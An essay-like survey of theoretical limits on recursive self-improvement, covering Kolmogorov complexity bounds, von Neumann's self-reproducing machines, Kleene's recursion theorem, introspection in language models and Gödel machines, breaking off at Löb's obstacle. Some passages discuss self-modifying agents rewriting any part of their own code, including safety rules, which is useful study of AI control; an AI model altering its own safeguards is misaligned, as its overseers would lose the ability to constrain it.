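AM, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s, started with some basic mathematical ideas and used rules of thumb to invent new ones and judge how interesting they were. It rediscovered prime numbers. Its successor, Eurisko, could also revise the rules of thumb, so it could change part of its own method of improvement. Both programs did well at first and then stalled. Lenat later attributed much of AM's success to the programming language he had written it in, which suited elementary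 mathematics so well that small changes to short programs often produced meaningful ideas. That advantage disappeared as AM moved away from the ideas it had started with.

The most obvious way for a program to extend its abilities is to write more code. Automatic programming was a strong field for the first 25 years of AI research, but it almost vanished soon after 1980. Hall found only one strong remnant, genetic programming, and it reached the same limit as Lenat's programs.

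Supporters of the dictum also offer the theoretical explanation that any usable learner will be limited. A learner needs some built-in bias about what kinds of pattern to expect. A strong bias makes learning fast but restricts what can be learned, while a weak bias makes learning too slow for sizable problems.

None of this supports the prior-capability argument directly. The dictum is about improvement without limit, whereas the prior-capability argument would rule out even one improvement, so a closed system that got better for a week and then stalled would refute it. The record of failure does suggest that each improvement may take more computation to find than the last. Suppose the successor in the worked example looks for a further improvement, and that a search of 2⁶⁰ steps would halve the steps it needs per problem to 2¹⁹. The improvement would be logically possible but impractical,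 because the search would use more steps than it saved until the successor had solved 2⁴¹ problems, or about two trillion.

Hall himself rejects the dictum because, he says, it generalises from brains and programs below some threshold of ability. He argues that evolution faced the same difficulty as AM. Each new structure enlarged the space of possibilities it had to search, which should have stalled it at single-celled life but didn't. His main example is science. Individual researchers grow old and get stuck in their ideas, but the scientific community keeps learning, with no upper bound in sight. Hall reasons that if engineers can build one machine as intelligent as a person, they can build a community of them. This is good evidence that improvement can continue for a very long time, but it isn't evidence about closed systems, because scientists learn from the outside world by running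 experiments.

Part of Hall's case is now out of date. In 2007 he called automatic programming one of the most poorly developed subfields of AI, and predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes rapid growth in AI capabilities over the past five years. Unlike the closed systems in Mahoney's message, the systems behind this growth learn from vast amounts of human writing, run on chips that people keep improving, and face tests that they didn't set themselves.

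## Can a program write a program more complex than itself?

In the 2008 message, Mahoney also made a more technical argument against recursive self-improvement, writing that "a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity." A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and algorithmic complexity is another name for Kolmogorov complexity, or K. Unlike the plain argument, this one is close to a theorem. If a program gets no outside input, its successor can be more complex than it by only a small, fixed amount. It is much less clear that complexity has anything to do with capability.

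### Complexity as the length of the shortest program

K(x) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. One line of code can print a million-bit string that repeats "01" half a million times, so that string's K is perhaps a few hundred bits. A record of a million coin flips is also a million bits long, but it almost certainly has no pattern to exploit, so a program that prints it has to contain it, and its K is about a million bits.

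Most strings can't be produced by a program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself.

K can be low even when an object looks complicated. The first million binary digits of π look as random as the coin flips, but a short program can calculate them. K depends on the programming language, but switching between two languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can include a translator for the other. The definition sets no limit on how long the shortest program may run.

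### One generation

Suppose that program p takes no input and outputs its successor, q. Anyone who has the shortest program for p can turn it into a program for q by adding one instruction: build p, run it, and print what it prints. Hence

K(q) ≤ K(p) + c

where c is the length of the added instruction, which is the same for every p. The successor may have a thousand times as many lines of code as its parent, but the parent plus c bits is already a full description of it.

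Mahoney's version leaves out the constant, and without it the claim is false. Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample on the same mailing list a week later. In it, a machine builds a copy of itself that differs only in having a model number one higher. Model 1 builds model 2, model 2 builds model 3, and so on forever, producing infinitely many different machines. Only finitely many machines can have a complexity no greater than model 1's, because there are only finitely many programs of that length or less. Some model must therefore be more complex than model 1. The first such model was built by a machine no more complex than model 1, so that machine built something more complex than itself.

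The same reasoning applies to much more than model numbers. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016), Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil prove that any computable system that keeps producing new states will eventually exceed any given level of complexity. They point out that even a trivial program that lists all strings in order does this.

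Complexity need not rise steadily from one model to the next. Model 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is simpler than most of the models before it, because its number has a short description, "a one followed by a thousand zeros". A successor can also be simpler because it is better organised. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) describes a successor that compresses what earlier versions spread over several structures.

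### A million generations

Applying the one-step bound again and again would allow c extra bits in every generation, which could add up to a lot. A better argument gives a much lower limit. To reproduce the nth program in a line of descent, one needs only the first program, the number n, and a loop that runs each program to get the next and stops at the nth. So

K(pₙ) ≤ K(p₁) + K(n) + c′

where c′ is the length of the loop. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues use the same bound for any system that develops from a starting state by a fixed rule.

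K(n) is small even when n is large. A standard code, which Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, also uses, writes the number n in at most

log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1

bits. The first term is for the number itself, and the others show where it ends. For n = 1,000,000 the first term is about 20 and the rest come to about 10. Apart from the fixed loop, then, the millionth program can be at most 30 bits more complex than the first, which is about four characters of text. A gain of 1,000 bits would take around 2⁹⁸⁰ generations, and the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

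Mahoney reached the same limit. According to Yampolskiy, Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program is O(log n), meaning it grows no faster than a multiple of log n. The expression omits the first program's complexity because that stays constant as n grows. Yampolskiy concludes that recursive self-improvement could add very little knowledge in practice. This follows only if K measures knowledge.

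### Defining improvement without K

In his own model, Mahoney defines improvement by results. A goal is a function G that gives every possible output a score. A program has that goal if its score never falls as it gets more time to run, and keeps rising without reaching a maximum. Roughly, program Q improves on program P if both have the goal and Q scores higher in the same time. An improving sequence is an infinite list of programs, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, in which each improves on the one before. P₁ counts as recursively self-improving if every program in the list outputs the next one when given the special input −1.

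Very simple programs can meet this definition. Suppose the goal is to output a large number, and that program Pᵢ, given t steps, outputs i × t. On receiving −1, it prints a copy of itself with i raised by one. This is de Blanc's machine with a goal added. After a million generations, the score for a given running time is a million times what it was at the start, provided there is enough time to write the answer down. K has risen by only about 30 bits plus the length of the loop. The bound on complexity holds throughout but does not limit the score.

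Wang (2018) makes another attempt in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, starting with a finite set of programs, one of which is the best. Each program writes other programs from the set at random, with its own fixed probabilities. The current program writes a candidate, which takes over if it has a better score, and the process repeats.

The score is the average number of steps a program needs to reach the best one. The number of steps depends on which candidates the process accepts, which in turn depends on the scores. Wang avoids this circularity by working backwards from the best program, at each stage scoring the program with the shortest average route to it. In an example with four programs, the second-best writes the best one three times in four, so it needs 4/3 steps on average. The worst can't write the best program directly, but it often writes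 the second-best, so it needs about three steps on average. An agent that can't write a certain program may therefore still be able to write a successor that can.

Wang simulated sets of up to 2²⁰ (about a million) programs. The number of steps needed to reach the best program grew with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the set added roughly the same number of steps. All 100 runs on a set of the largest size reached the best program.

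That would be very fast self-improvement, but most of the speed came from scores that Wang had calculated in advance. Wang admits that calculating them took longer than searching through every program for the best one. The simulation shows that a program can improve quickly if it already has a measure of how close each candidate is to the goal. Wang suggests replacing the scores with a test of how well each program does on design tasks, but did not simulate this.

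### Short programs that never finish

A program of a page or two could play perfect chess by following every legal line of play to the end of the game. Its Kolmogorov complexity (K) is tiny, but like a program that tries every possible password, it would take far too long to be useful.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, plays board games far better than any person and learned by playing against itself. A comment on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares AlphaZero after one practice game with AlphaZero after 10²⁰. The two have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity (K), because the same source code produces both and only the few characters that set the number of games differ. This assumes that AlphaZero's random choices come from a formula, as they usually do on a computer. But the version that has played 10²⁰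 games is a much better opponent for someone who wants to play Go now and can't wait for the other version to practice that much.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) treats AlphaZero as a puzzle for information theory. AlphaZero used no human games, only the rules and a learning procedure, which are both easy to describe, yet its trained network takes up megabytes. Measured by K, those megabytes contain almost nothing new, since a short program could regenerate them by repeating the training. The paper attributes this result to the assumption of unlimited computation. When computation is limited, having the training program is very different from having the trained network.

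If the definition of complexity includes a time limit, the one-step bound fails. Let Kᵀ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within T steps. The proof of the bound described the successor by running its parent, which works only if the parent can finish within T steps. In the previous section's worked example, the parent searched for ten hours to find a faster method. A program that has to print that method within one second can't repeat the search, so it may have to contain the whole method. Under a fixed time limit, a successor can therefore be much more complex than the program that wrote it.

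Finzi and colleagues tested how much learnable structure computation can add. They used cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that change at every step according to their own value and their neighbours'. There are 256 rules of this kind, so eight bits are enough to specify one. The researchers trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. The rules were equally short, but the models' progress differed between them. The models quickly learned all there was to learn under rule 15 and made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54 they kept improving as they got more computing power, because the rule produces recurring patterns that interact in partly predictable ways.

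A further experiment with rule 54 shows why a good program may need to be long. Models with too little computing power to work through every step had to learn a growing collection of patterns and how they interact. Above a certain amount of computing power, a model that worked step by step suddenly did better, apparently because it had found the rule itself. The best program was thus longer when computing power was limited than when it was plentiful.

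High K doesn't indicate ability either. If a program appends a million coin flips to its own code, its K rises by about a million bits, but it gets no better at anything. Some mathematicians prefer measures that give low values to random objects as well as to regular ones. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues studied three of these measures and found that a computable system can still pass through states that count as complex, but no general procedure can find those states.

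### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, answered the complexity argument in his 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence*. He accepts that a closed system can't raise its own Kolmogorov complexity, leaving aside de Blanc's small exception, but denies that this limits its intelligence.

His first example is the universe. Suppose the laws of physics take 500 bits to write down and determine everything that happens. A 500-bit program could then print the history of the universe. A program that prints only the Earth also has to specify where the Earth is, which takes far more information. The Earth therefore has a much higher K than the universe.

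A few lines of code can print every possible program in order of length, including every successor anyone will ever build. To print only the best one, the code must also specify its position in the list, which takes about as many bits to write as the program itself. A short test can replace the position if it recognises good programs within a set number of steps. "The first program that passes this test" is then a short description of a good program, however long that program is. A simple parent can therefore have a very capable successor without breaking the bound on complexity. The obstacle is the time it would take to search the list.

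Yudkowsky also imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves and builds a civilisation across many galaxies. However much that civilisation learns, its K stays at 400 bits. A single mind within it has a far higher K, because picking out one mind among so many takes a lot of information, but nobody would call that mind more powerful than the whole civilisation.

Yudkowsky does accept one limit. The Busy Beaver problem is to find the longest that a machine with a given number of internal states can run and still eventually stop. As the number of states increases, the answer grows faster than any function a program can calculate. Yudkowsky expects that a self-improving mind with no senses could never solve the problem for 100 states. He doesn't expect humanity's descendants to solve it either, even with infinite space and time, so this limit is too high to matter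 for any agent that people might build.

### Does better prediction need a longer program?

The argument has come back since 2008. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* replies to a version by a Twitter user called Anton, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the world.
2. A more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it has a higher K.
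3. To improve itself, a program would have to output a program with a higher K than its own.
4. No program can do that.

De Blanc's machines are counterexamples to the fourth step as stated, though a version that allows for the constant is true. The post's objection is to the second step. An ideal reasoner, which starts with sensible expectations and updates them correctly on everything it observes, needs only a fairly short program, but a bad reasoner can have an enormous K because it takes a lot of information to specify how it goes wrong in each situation.

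One comment compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured points and draws straight lines between them. The second stores the ball's starting position and velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity, and calculates the curve from these. The second program is more accurate and contains less data.

Another commenter defends Anton by reading the argument more narrowly. Suppose the parent program is the shortest one that predicts with a given accuracy. Any more accurate program also reaches that accuracy, so it can't be shorter. This is correct, but it applies only when the parent is as short as possible for what it does. Human-written software and trained neural networks are far longer than that, so they can have successors that are both simpler and better.

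### Where capability does need complexity

The best argument for taking K seriously is a theorem by Legg about programs that predict sequences of bits. A predictor reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. It has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg gives every predictor unlimited time, memory and data, so none can fail merely by being slow.

For any predictor p, there is a sequence of bits that p guesses wrong every time. The first bit is the opposite of p's first guess, the second is the opposite of p's guess after seeing the first, and so on. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of p and an instruction to reverse each guess, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p.

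Now suppose that p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n. It can't learn the sequence that reverses its guesses, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than n. And since p is nearly as complex as the sequence, p's own complexity must be at least about n:

K(p) ≥ n − c

No simple program can learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. This limit is nearly exact, since Legg shows that some predictor of complexity n plus a small multiple of log n can learn every sequence of complexity up to n.

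Together with the bound on descendants, this limits self-improvement. If the first program in a closed line has a complexity of k bits, no descendant can learn every sequence up to a complexity much greater than k. After a million generations, the complexity up to which a descendant is guaranteed to learn every sequence can have grown by only about 30 bits plus a constant. For this one ability, Mahoney's claim is very nearly right, and objecting that K is the wrong measure doesn't refute it.

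Pointing out that K doesn't count computing time doesn't help much either. Legg notes that the theorem also holds for complexity measures that do, because reversing a guess takes almost no work. But the bound on descendants fails under a time limit, as the ten-hour search shows. By Legg's theorem, a powerful predictor would then still have to be complex, but a simple parent with enough time could write one.

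The limit also concerns a predictor that must learn every sequence up to some level of complexity, including one designed to defeat it. A predictor can learn individual sequences far more complex than itself. For example, if a sequence begins with a million coin flips and continues with endless zeros, a program that always guesses 0 will be right about every term after the flips. Most useful kinds of prediction don't require success on every possible sequence. A weather forecaster, for instance, doesn't need to predict a sequence made by reversing its own forecasts.

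The theorem makes complexity necessary for this ability, but not sufficient. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. The proof that no program can solve it in general also shows that a machine with 500 internal states can solve it at most for machines of about 500 states. Yudkowsky would be astonished if a 500-state machine could solve it even for machines of 50 states. If real programs fall that far short of what their complexity allows, they can improve a great deal before reaching the limit.

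### Information from outside

All of these bounds assume a closed system. If the parent reads some data x before it writes its successor, the limit becomes

K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(x) + c

An agent that reads a gigabyte of text (eight billion bits) could in principle give its successor billions of bits that the agent did not start with. By comparison, a closed line of programs gains about 30 bits in a million generations. McCabe, who stated the theorem on the mailing list in 2008, thought the input to any real device would be so complex that "the whole issue is moot".

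Some information that an agent lacks can come only from outside it. If someone flips a coin and hides the result, an agent can't find out how it landed by designing a cleverer successor. According to a comment on *Contra Anton*, this is the true part of Anton's argument, and people who expect recursive self-improvement don't deny it. They expect an agent to draw more conclusions from what it already knows, read more of the data already available to it, and carry out more plans at once.

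More data does not always mean more ability, since random noise raises the limit as much as a physics textbook of the same compressed size. Yudkowsky also doubts that observation adds much to mathematics, because a closed system with enough memory could simulate any experience it might have had and learn the same lesson. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is sceptical about self-improvement and also cites the data-processing inequality (processing data can't add information about its source). But even this paper accepts that such a limit does not determine which method to use below it.

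Mahoney's rule against outside information excludes many processes from recursive self-improvement. In September 2008 Mahoney listed machine learning, human education, evolution and economic development among them. The bound on closed systems therefore does not limit these processes. It does apply to AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and a learning procedure but still became superhuman at chess.

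## Does an agent have to understand itself before it can improve itself?

Limits on complexity leave a self-modifying agent plenty of room to improve, but a lack of self-knowledge might still stop it. To rewrite itself, an agent needs access to its own design and seems to need some idea of what that design does. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the late 1940s how a machine can contain a description of its own design. It is harder to say whether the machine must also understand that design.

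### Von Neumann's threshold

*Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, a posthumous 1966 book of von Neumann's lectures and drafts, describes two beliefs that seem obvious but contradict each other. The first comes from factories, where a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes because it must contain a full description of them as well as the means to make them. Machines should therefore be able to build only simpler machines. The other belief comes from biology, where today's organisms descend from ancestors too simple to have contained a description of them.

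Von Neumann proposed that machines below a critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while larger ones can build machines as complex as themselves or more so, in a process that can become "explosive". For machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, he guessed that the critical size would be in the millions of parts.

He never proved this. He used "complexity" to mean roughly what a machine can do, or "the potentiality to do things", and said that nobody yet knew how to measure it. In a later manuscript he promised full answers about whether machines can build and reproduce machines, but wrote that someone would have to define efficiency before anyone could answer whether machines can progress to more efficient types.

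### A machine with its own blueprint

Von Neumann worked out how a machine could make a complete copy of itself. The machine can't do this simply by storing a full description of itself, because the description doesn't fit. In one version of his theory, machines are patterns on a grid, and a description lists the state of every cell. A machine that fills a rectangle of 1,000 cells needs a description at least 2,012 cells long. Enlarging the machine to hold the description doesn't help, because the description then has to cover the larger machine.

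His solution was to put the description on a tape attached to the machine, and to leave the tape itself out of the description. The machine has three parts:

- a constructor, which builds whatever the tape describes
- a copier, which duplicates any tape without interpreting it
- a controller, which runs the other two, attaches the new tape to the new machine and releases it

If the tape describes these three parts, the constructor builds a second set of them and the copier makes a second tape. The result is a duplicate that can also reproduce itself. The machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as an object to copy. Because the copier reproduces the tape, the tape doesn't have to describe itself. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann compared the tape to a gene. Cells use DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and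 copying it when they divide.

The copier works from a tape instead of copying the machine directly because reading the tape doesn't change it. To find out what state a part of the machine is in, the copier would have to stimulate the part and observe the reaction. In a working machine, this could set off other parts and change the original during the copying.

The tape can also describe a device that the parent lacks. The parent then builds a child with the device, and the child's copy of the tape passes it on to later generations. This is a counterexample to the belief about factories, since the parent needed only a description of the device and a general ability to follow descriptions. But somebody or something still has to write the description, and von Neumann accepted that a description is as complex as the machine it describes. In his scheme, new designs could come from random changes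 to the tape. Most such changes would be fatal, but one that altered only the extra device would produce a working machine with a different device.

### Programs that print themselves

The same trick works in software. Here is an English version, adapted from the lecture notes *Recursion Theorem*:

Write these words twice, using quotation marks the second time: "Write these words twice, using quotation marks the second time:"

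Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the instruction itself. A blog post, *Kleene's Recursion Theorem*, has an equivalent program in the language Python:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The first half stores a piece of text under the name s. The second half prints that text, replacing %r with a quoted copy of the text and %% with a single %. The output is exactly the line above. Like von Neumann's tape, the stored text has two uses, as a template and as the material that fills it.

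The logician Stephen Kleene had proved a much more general result in 1938. Let p be any procedure that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some data d. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that there is a program e for which

e(d) = p(e, d)

for all data d. In other words, e does whatever p would do if someone gave p the text of e. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem* puts it informally as "Every Turing machine can obtain its own description." The programming language needs no special feature for this.

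A program can also do more with its own text than print it. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) describes a program that outputs 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. Another program could search its own text for a slow instruction and print a version of itself with a faster one, which would be a simple form of self-improvement.

### The Munchausen obstacle

Yampolskiy doubts that a system can understand itself well enough to keep improving. He calls this difficulty the "Munchausen obstacle", after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. He points out that a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and that the least complex system able to improve itself recursively might likewise be too complex to understand itself. He adds that the intelligence needed for self-understanding might grow exponentially with complexity, so a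 system that understood itself completely at first could lose that ability as it improved. He gives no evidence that the growth would be exponential.

He also argues that a system needs all its memory to model itself, which leaves no room to record the result. Any memory added to hold it becomes part of the system, so the model has to include that memory too, and so on forever.

A system cannot hold a complete model of everything in its memory at a given moment. But a program's text usually takes up only part of the memory in which it runs, and Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can have its own text without an infinite regress. An agent can also test a copy of itself on a second computer, without modelling the computer that records the results.

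A program can simulate itself, as long as the simulation stops after a set number of steps. Suppose that simulating one step takes ten real steps, and that a program simulates its own first million. In those million steps, the simulated copy can simulate only 100,000 steps of a further copy, which can simulate only 10,000 steps of the next. Six levels below the first copy, the series ends with a single step. The regress is therefore finite, but the program takes ten million steps to compute what it does in its first million, so the simulation doesn't predict any of its future behavior. This partly supports Yampolskiy's claim that an agent can't predict what it will think without thinking it first, although some programs do have shortcuts.

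### Having a description and predicting what it will do

Kleene's theorem gives a program its own description but no general way to work out what it will do. The theorem also helps to prove that no such way exists. Lawrence University's *A machine that prints its own description* supposes that a procedure, H, correctly predicts how any program will respond to any input. It then constructs a program, B, that obtains its own text, runs H on it, and does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about B, so no procedure can correctly predict what every program will do.

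Von Neumann drew the same contrast from Turing's work. He said that one machine can do anything that any machine can do, but "you cannot build an organ which tells you whether it can be done". He also thought that simple objects are easier to describe than to make, but that it is harder to say what a complicated object can do than to make it. He credited this idea to a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, knew of no such theorem and wrote to Gödel to ask about it. Gödel guessed that von Neumann might have been thinking of Turing's universal machine. No procedure predicts everything that machine will do, so a complete description of its behaviour would have to list infinitely many cases.

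Yampolskiy remarks that people have access to their own source code, DNA, but don't understand how it produces their intelligence. Anyone can download a human genome, which has about three billion letters, but scientists can reliably predict how a change would affect a person's mind for very few of them.

Like Legg's theorem about predictors, this proof rules out only a method that never fails. An agent can still predict the effect of many particular changes. It can be sure, for example, that deleting a line of code that never runs will leave its answers the same. Understanding can also be partial, although Yampolskiy's squirrel makes it look like something a system either has or lacks. An agent can understand its memory system well enough to fix it without understanding anything else about itself, just as an engineer who repairs an aircraft's brakes may know very little about its engines.

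### Does lasting improvement require introspection?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, apply von Neumann's idea of a critical size to AI. They argue that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it is capable of introspection. By this they mean that the system can simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults, not that it has conscious experience.

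Their model is a program that reads its own text, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result and writes a modified version, which then takes over. Kleene's theorem guarantees that such programs exist. Zhang and colleagues prove several things about them:

1. **Any program is within reach.** Through some series of rewrites, the program can turn into any other program. No part of its text is permanently safe from change, so a safety rule written into the text needs enforcement from outside.
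2. **Complete self-modification requires a self-description.** If a self-contained system can make any chosen change to any part of itself and leave the rest intact, it must have a body, a stored description of that body, and something that interprets the description.
3. **No test of improvement is always right.** No procedure can decide, for every possible successor, whether it meets a given standard of performance. For this reason the model judges a program only on a limited number of simulated steps.

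The paper also shows that, with a suitable choice of parts, its program is equivalent to a Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help.

The first result concerns what the program could become, not whether it would improve. In the proof, the program accepts every change and goes through all possible texts in order until it reaches the right one.

The second result comes closest to showing that introspection is necessary, but it follows almost directly from the definition. A system that can make any change must be able to make one that alters nothing, which requires outputting its whole text. An agent that can edit only its harness doesn't meet the definition, yet it can still improve. The theorem also excludes systems that receive their code from outside, as a programming agent does when it opens its own source files. The theorem is about having a description,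 which isn't the hard part, since the Python program above already combines a stored description with code that interprets it, without understanding anything.

The threshold is Zhang and colleagues' conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with the architecture of their model. They don't claim that such a system's performance would keep rising, and they leave open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual.

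### What language models know about themselves

Zhang and colleagues then review experiments on language models and conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection", a patchy and unreliable kind of self-knowledge. Some results are positive. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that larger models are better at judging whether their own answers are correct. Betley and colleagues (2025) used further training to give models new tendencies, such as risk-taking, and found that the models could accurately describe these tendencies.

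The evidence conflicts on whether a model has any special access to itself. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues (2025) compared what 21 models reported about language with the probabilities the models actually assigned, and found that a model's reports matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a similar model.

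Models have also had trouble using self-knowledge to improve. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that, without outside feedback, models could not correct their own reasoning and often did worse after revising it. In Self-Refine, a 2023 method, a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own output, but the gains level off after a few rounds. Both results come from models far weaker than those of late 2026, so they are poor evidence of what current models can do.

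Zhang and colleagues suggest three possible causes: models can't inspect all their own parameters, they do a limited amount of computation for each word they produce, and what they say about themselves may simply imitate their training text. They argue that a model can describe itself only approximately because its parameters are numbers rather than symbols, so errors would build up over many rounds. This is unconvincing, because a computer stores parameters as a finite string of bits, which an agent with access to the file can copy perfectly. But the agent can't easily look at billions of numbers and tell which ones to change.

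### Improving what nobody understands

Evolution is the clearest case of improvement without understanding. No ancestor of the squirrel understood brains, yet squirrels have much better brains than their distant ancestors. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machines could improve in the same way. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, describes his as capable of evolving towards greater complexity.

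Zhang and colleagues assume away improvement through random mutation. Their second theorem covers only changes that a system works out for itself, and they place random mutation in the range where von Neumann expected machines to degenerate. But von Neumann himself used random changes to the tape to explain how self-reproducing machines could vary, and Zhang and colleagues accept elsewhere in the paper that mutation and inheritance can produce more sophisticated machines. Their theorem therefore covers at most one way of improving.

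Engineers also improve things they don't understand. They had been making better steam engines for about a century when Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824. AI researchers understand only part of what goes on inside a foundation model, but they can change the training recipe, measure the result and keep the changes that work. An agent could use the same method to improve its successor.

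Understanding itself mainly saves an agent effort. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent can make 10,000 edits to its code, ten of which would help. If it tries them at random, it will need about 900 tests on average to find a helpful one. If it understands itself just well enough to pick out 200 promising edits, five of them helpful, it will need about 33. At an hour per test, that is a day and a half instead of more than five weeks. Even a rough self-model could therefore speed up improvement a great deal without being necessary for it.

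An agent that keeps an edit because it passed the tests may not know why the edit works, or what it will do in situations the tests left out. More computing time won't remove this drawback of trial and error.

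## Can an agent prove that its successor can be trusted?

Unlike a set of tests, a proof can cover every situation that its assumptions allow, so an agent could require a proof before it accepts any change to itself. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber designed an agent that does this and called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. But Gödel's theorems make it hard for an agent to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound.

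### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One is a problem solver, which can be an ordinary learning program and need not be very good. The other searches for a proof that some rewrite of the machine would be useful. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* gives the example of a robot that burns at least a litre of petrol an hour, must find hidden petrol depots, and earns reward in proportion to how long it survives.

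The proof searcher works from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Besides standard mathematics, they describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the machine's initial code, including the proof searcher itself
- whatever its designers know about how the environment responds to its actions
- the costs and rewards, and a utility function that defines the goal, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life

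A rewrite then takes four steps:

1. The searcher runs a small program that writes a candidate rewrite and a proof. Each line of the proof must be an axiom, follow from earlier lines by a rule of logic, or record something the machine has just read from its own memory. An invalid proof therefore can't arise.
2. The searcher checks whether the last line is a "target theorem", which states that running this rewrite at a certain moment has a higher expected utility than carrying on with the present code.
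3. It checks that this moment has not already passed, since a proof about the machine's state at noon may be worthless at one o'clock.
4. At that moment the rewrite runs. It can replace any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.

A proof of the target theorem shows that switching to the first provable improvement is better than waiting for a later one, because "carrying on with the present code" includes continuing the search and adopting whatever it finds. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal.

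When an agent proves that a rewrite of itself is optimal, the rewrite is optimal only relative to the agent's utility function and axioms. If the axioms about the environment are wrong, a valid proof can justify a harmful rewrite.

### Why useful proofs are rare

The search gives each proof-writing program a share of the available time that shrinks rapidly with the program's length. If programs are built from ten possible instructions and the shortest one that writes a useful proof is 20 instructions long, that program gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time. Even if it could write the proof in 1,000 steps, the search would need about 10²³ steps to produce it, or about three million years at a billion steps a second.

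Schmidhuber shows that this search is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor, which here is 10²⁰. The machine could in principle replace its searcher with a much better one, but it would have to use its current searcher to find the proof for that replacement.

Faster search helps only if a proof exists. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a Gödel machine has to pass up any improvement whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, and says humans can't do much either if no proof exists. This is a strange claim about engineering, where people routinely adopt improvements because they passed a test. To prove that a new search pattern would keep the robot alive longer, the machine needs axioms about where people hide petrol. It can prove very little from weak axioms, and strengthening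 them risks making them false.

Some cases look easier. The machine only has to show which of two utilities is higher, without calculating either. Schmidhuber suggests it might easily prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the time the change takes. But finding proofs sooner is useful only if they lead to rewrites that are improvements, so the machine would still have to do the hardest part, which is to show that it can rely on its own future proofs.

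Zhang and colleagues find that builders of practical self-improving systems have given up on proof and use tests and statistical estimates instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this too, although it is named after the Gödel machine, which changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial.

### Trusting a successor without predicting it

An agent can't check a smarter successor's decisions one by one in advance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who discuss what they call the Vingean principle. It holds that an agent can think about a smarter successor only in general terms, because predicting the successor's exact actions takes as much intelligence as the successor has.

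An agent that can't predict what a more capable successor will do might still be able to establish that the successor will pursue the right goal by sound methods. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, couldn't foresee its moves, or they could have played just as well themselves. But they knew from its code that it was choosing moves in order to win.

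*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent simpler than a Gödel machine. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component suggests other actions, each with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, or the default if it isn't.

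Anyone who believes that the agent's proof system proves only true things can see that this agent never does worse in expectation than its default. The argument doesn't depend on how clever the untrusted component is, so it should apply equally well to a much smarter successor with the same design. The difficulty comes when the agent itself tries to make this argument about its successor.

### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

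The agent can read its successor's code and confirm that the successor will depart from the default only when it has a proof. To conclude that the successor will act well, the agent also needs to know that whatever the successor proves about its actions is true. If both use the same proof system, the agent has to prove that its own system can be trusted.

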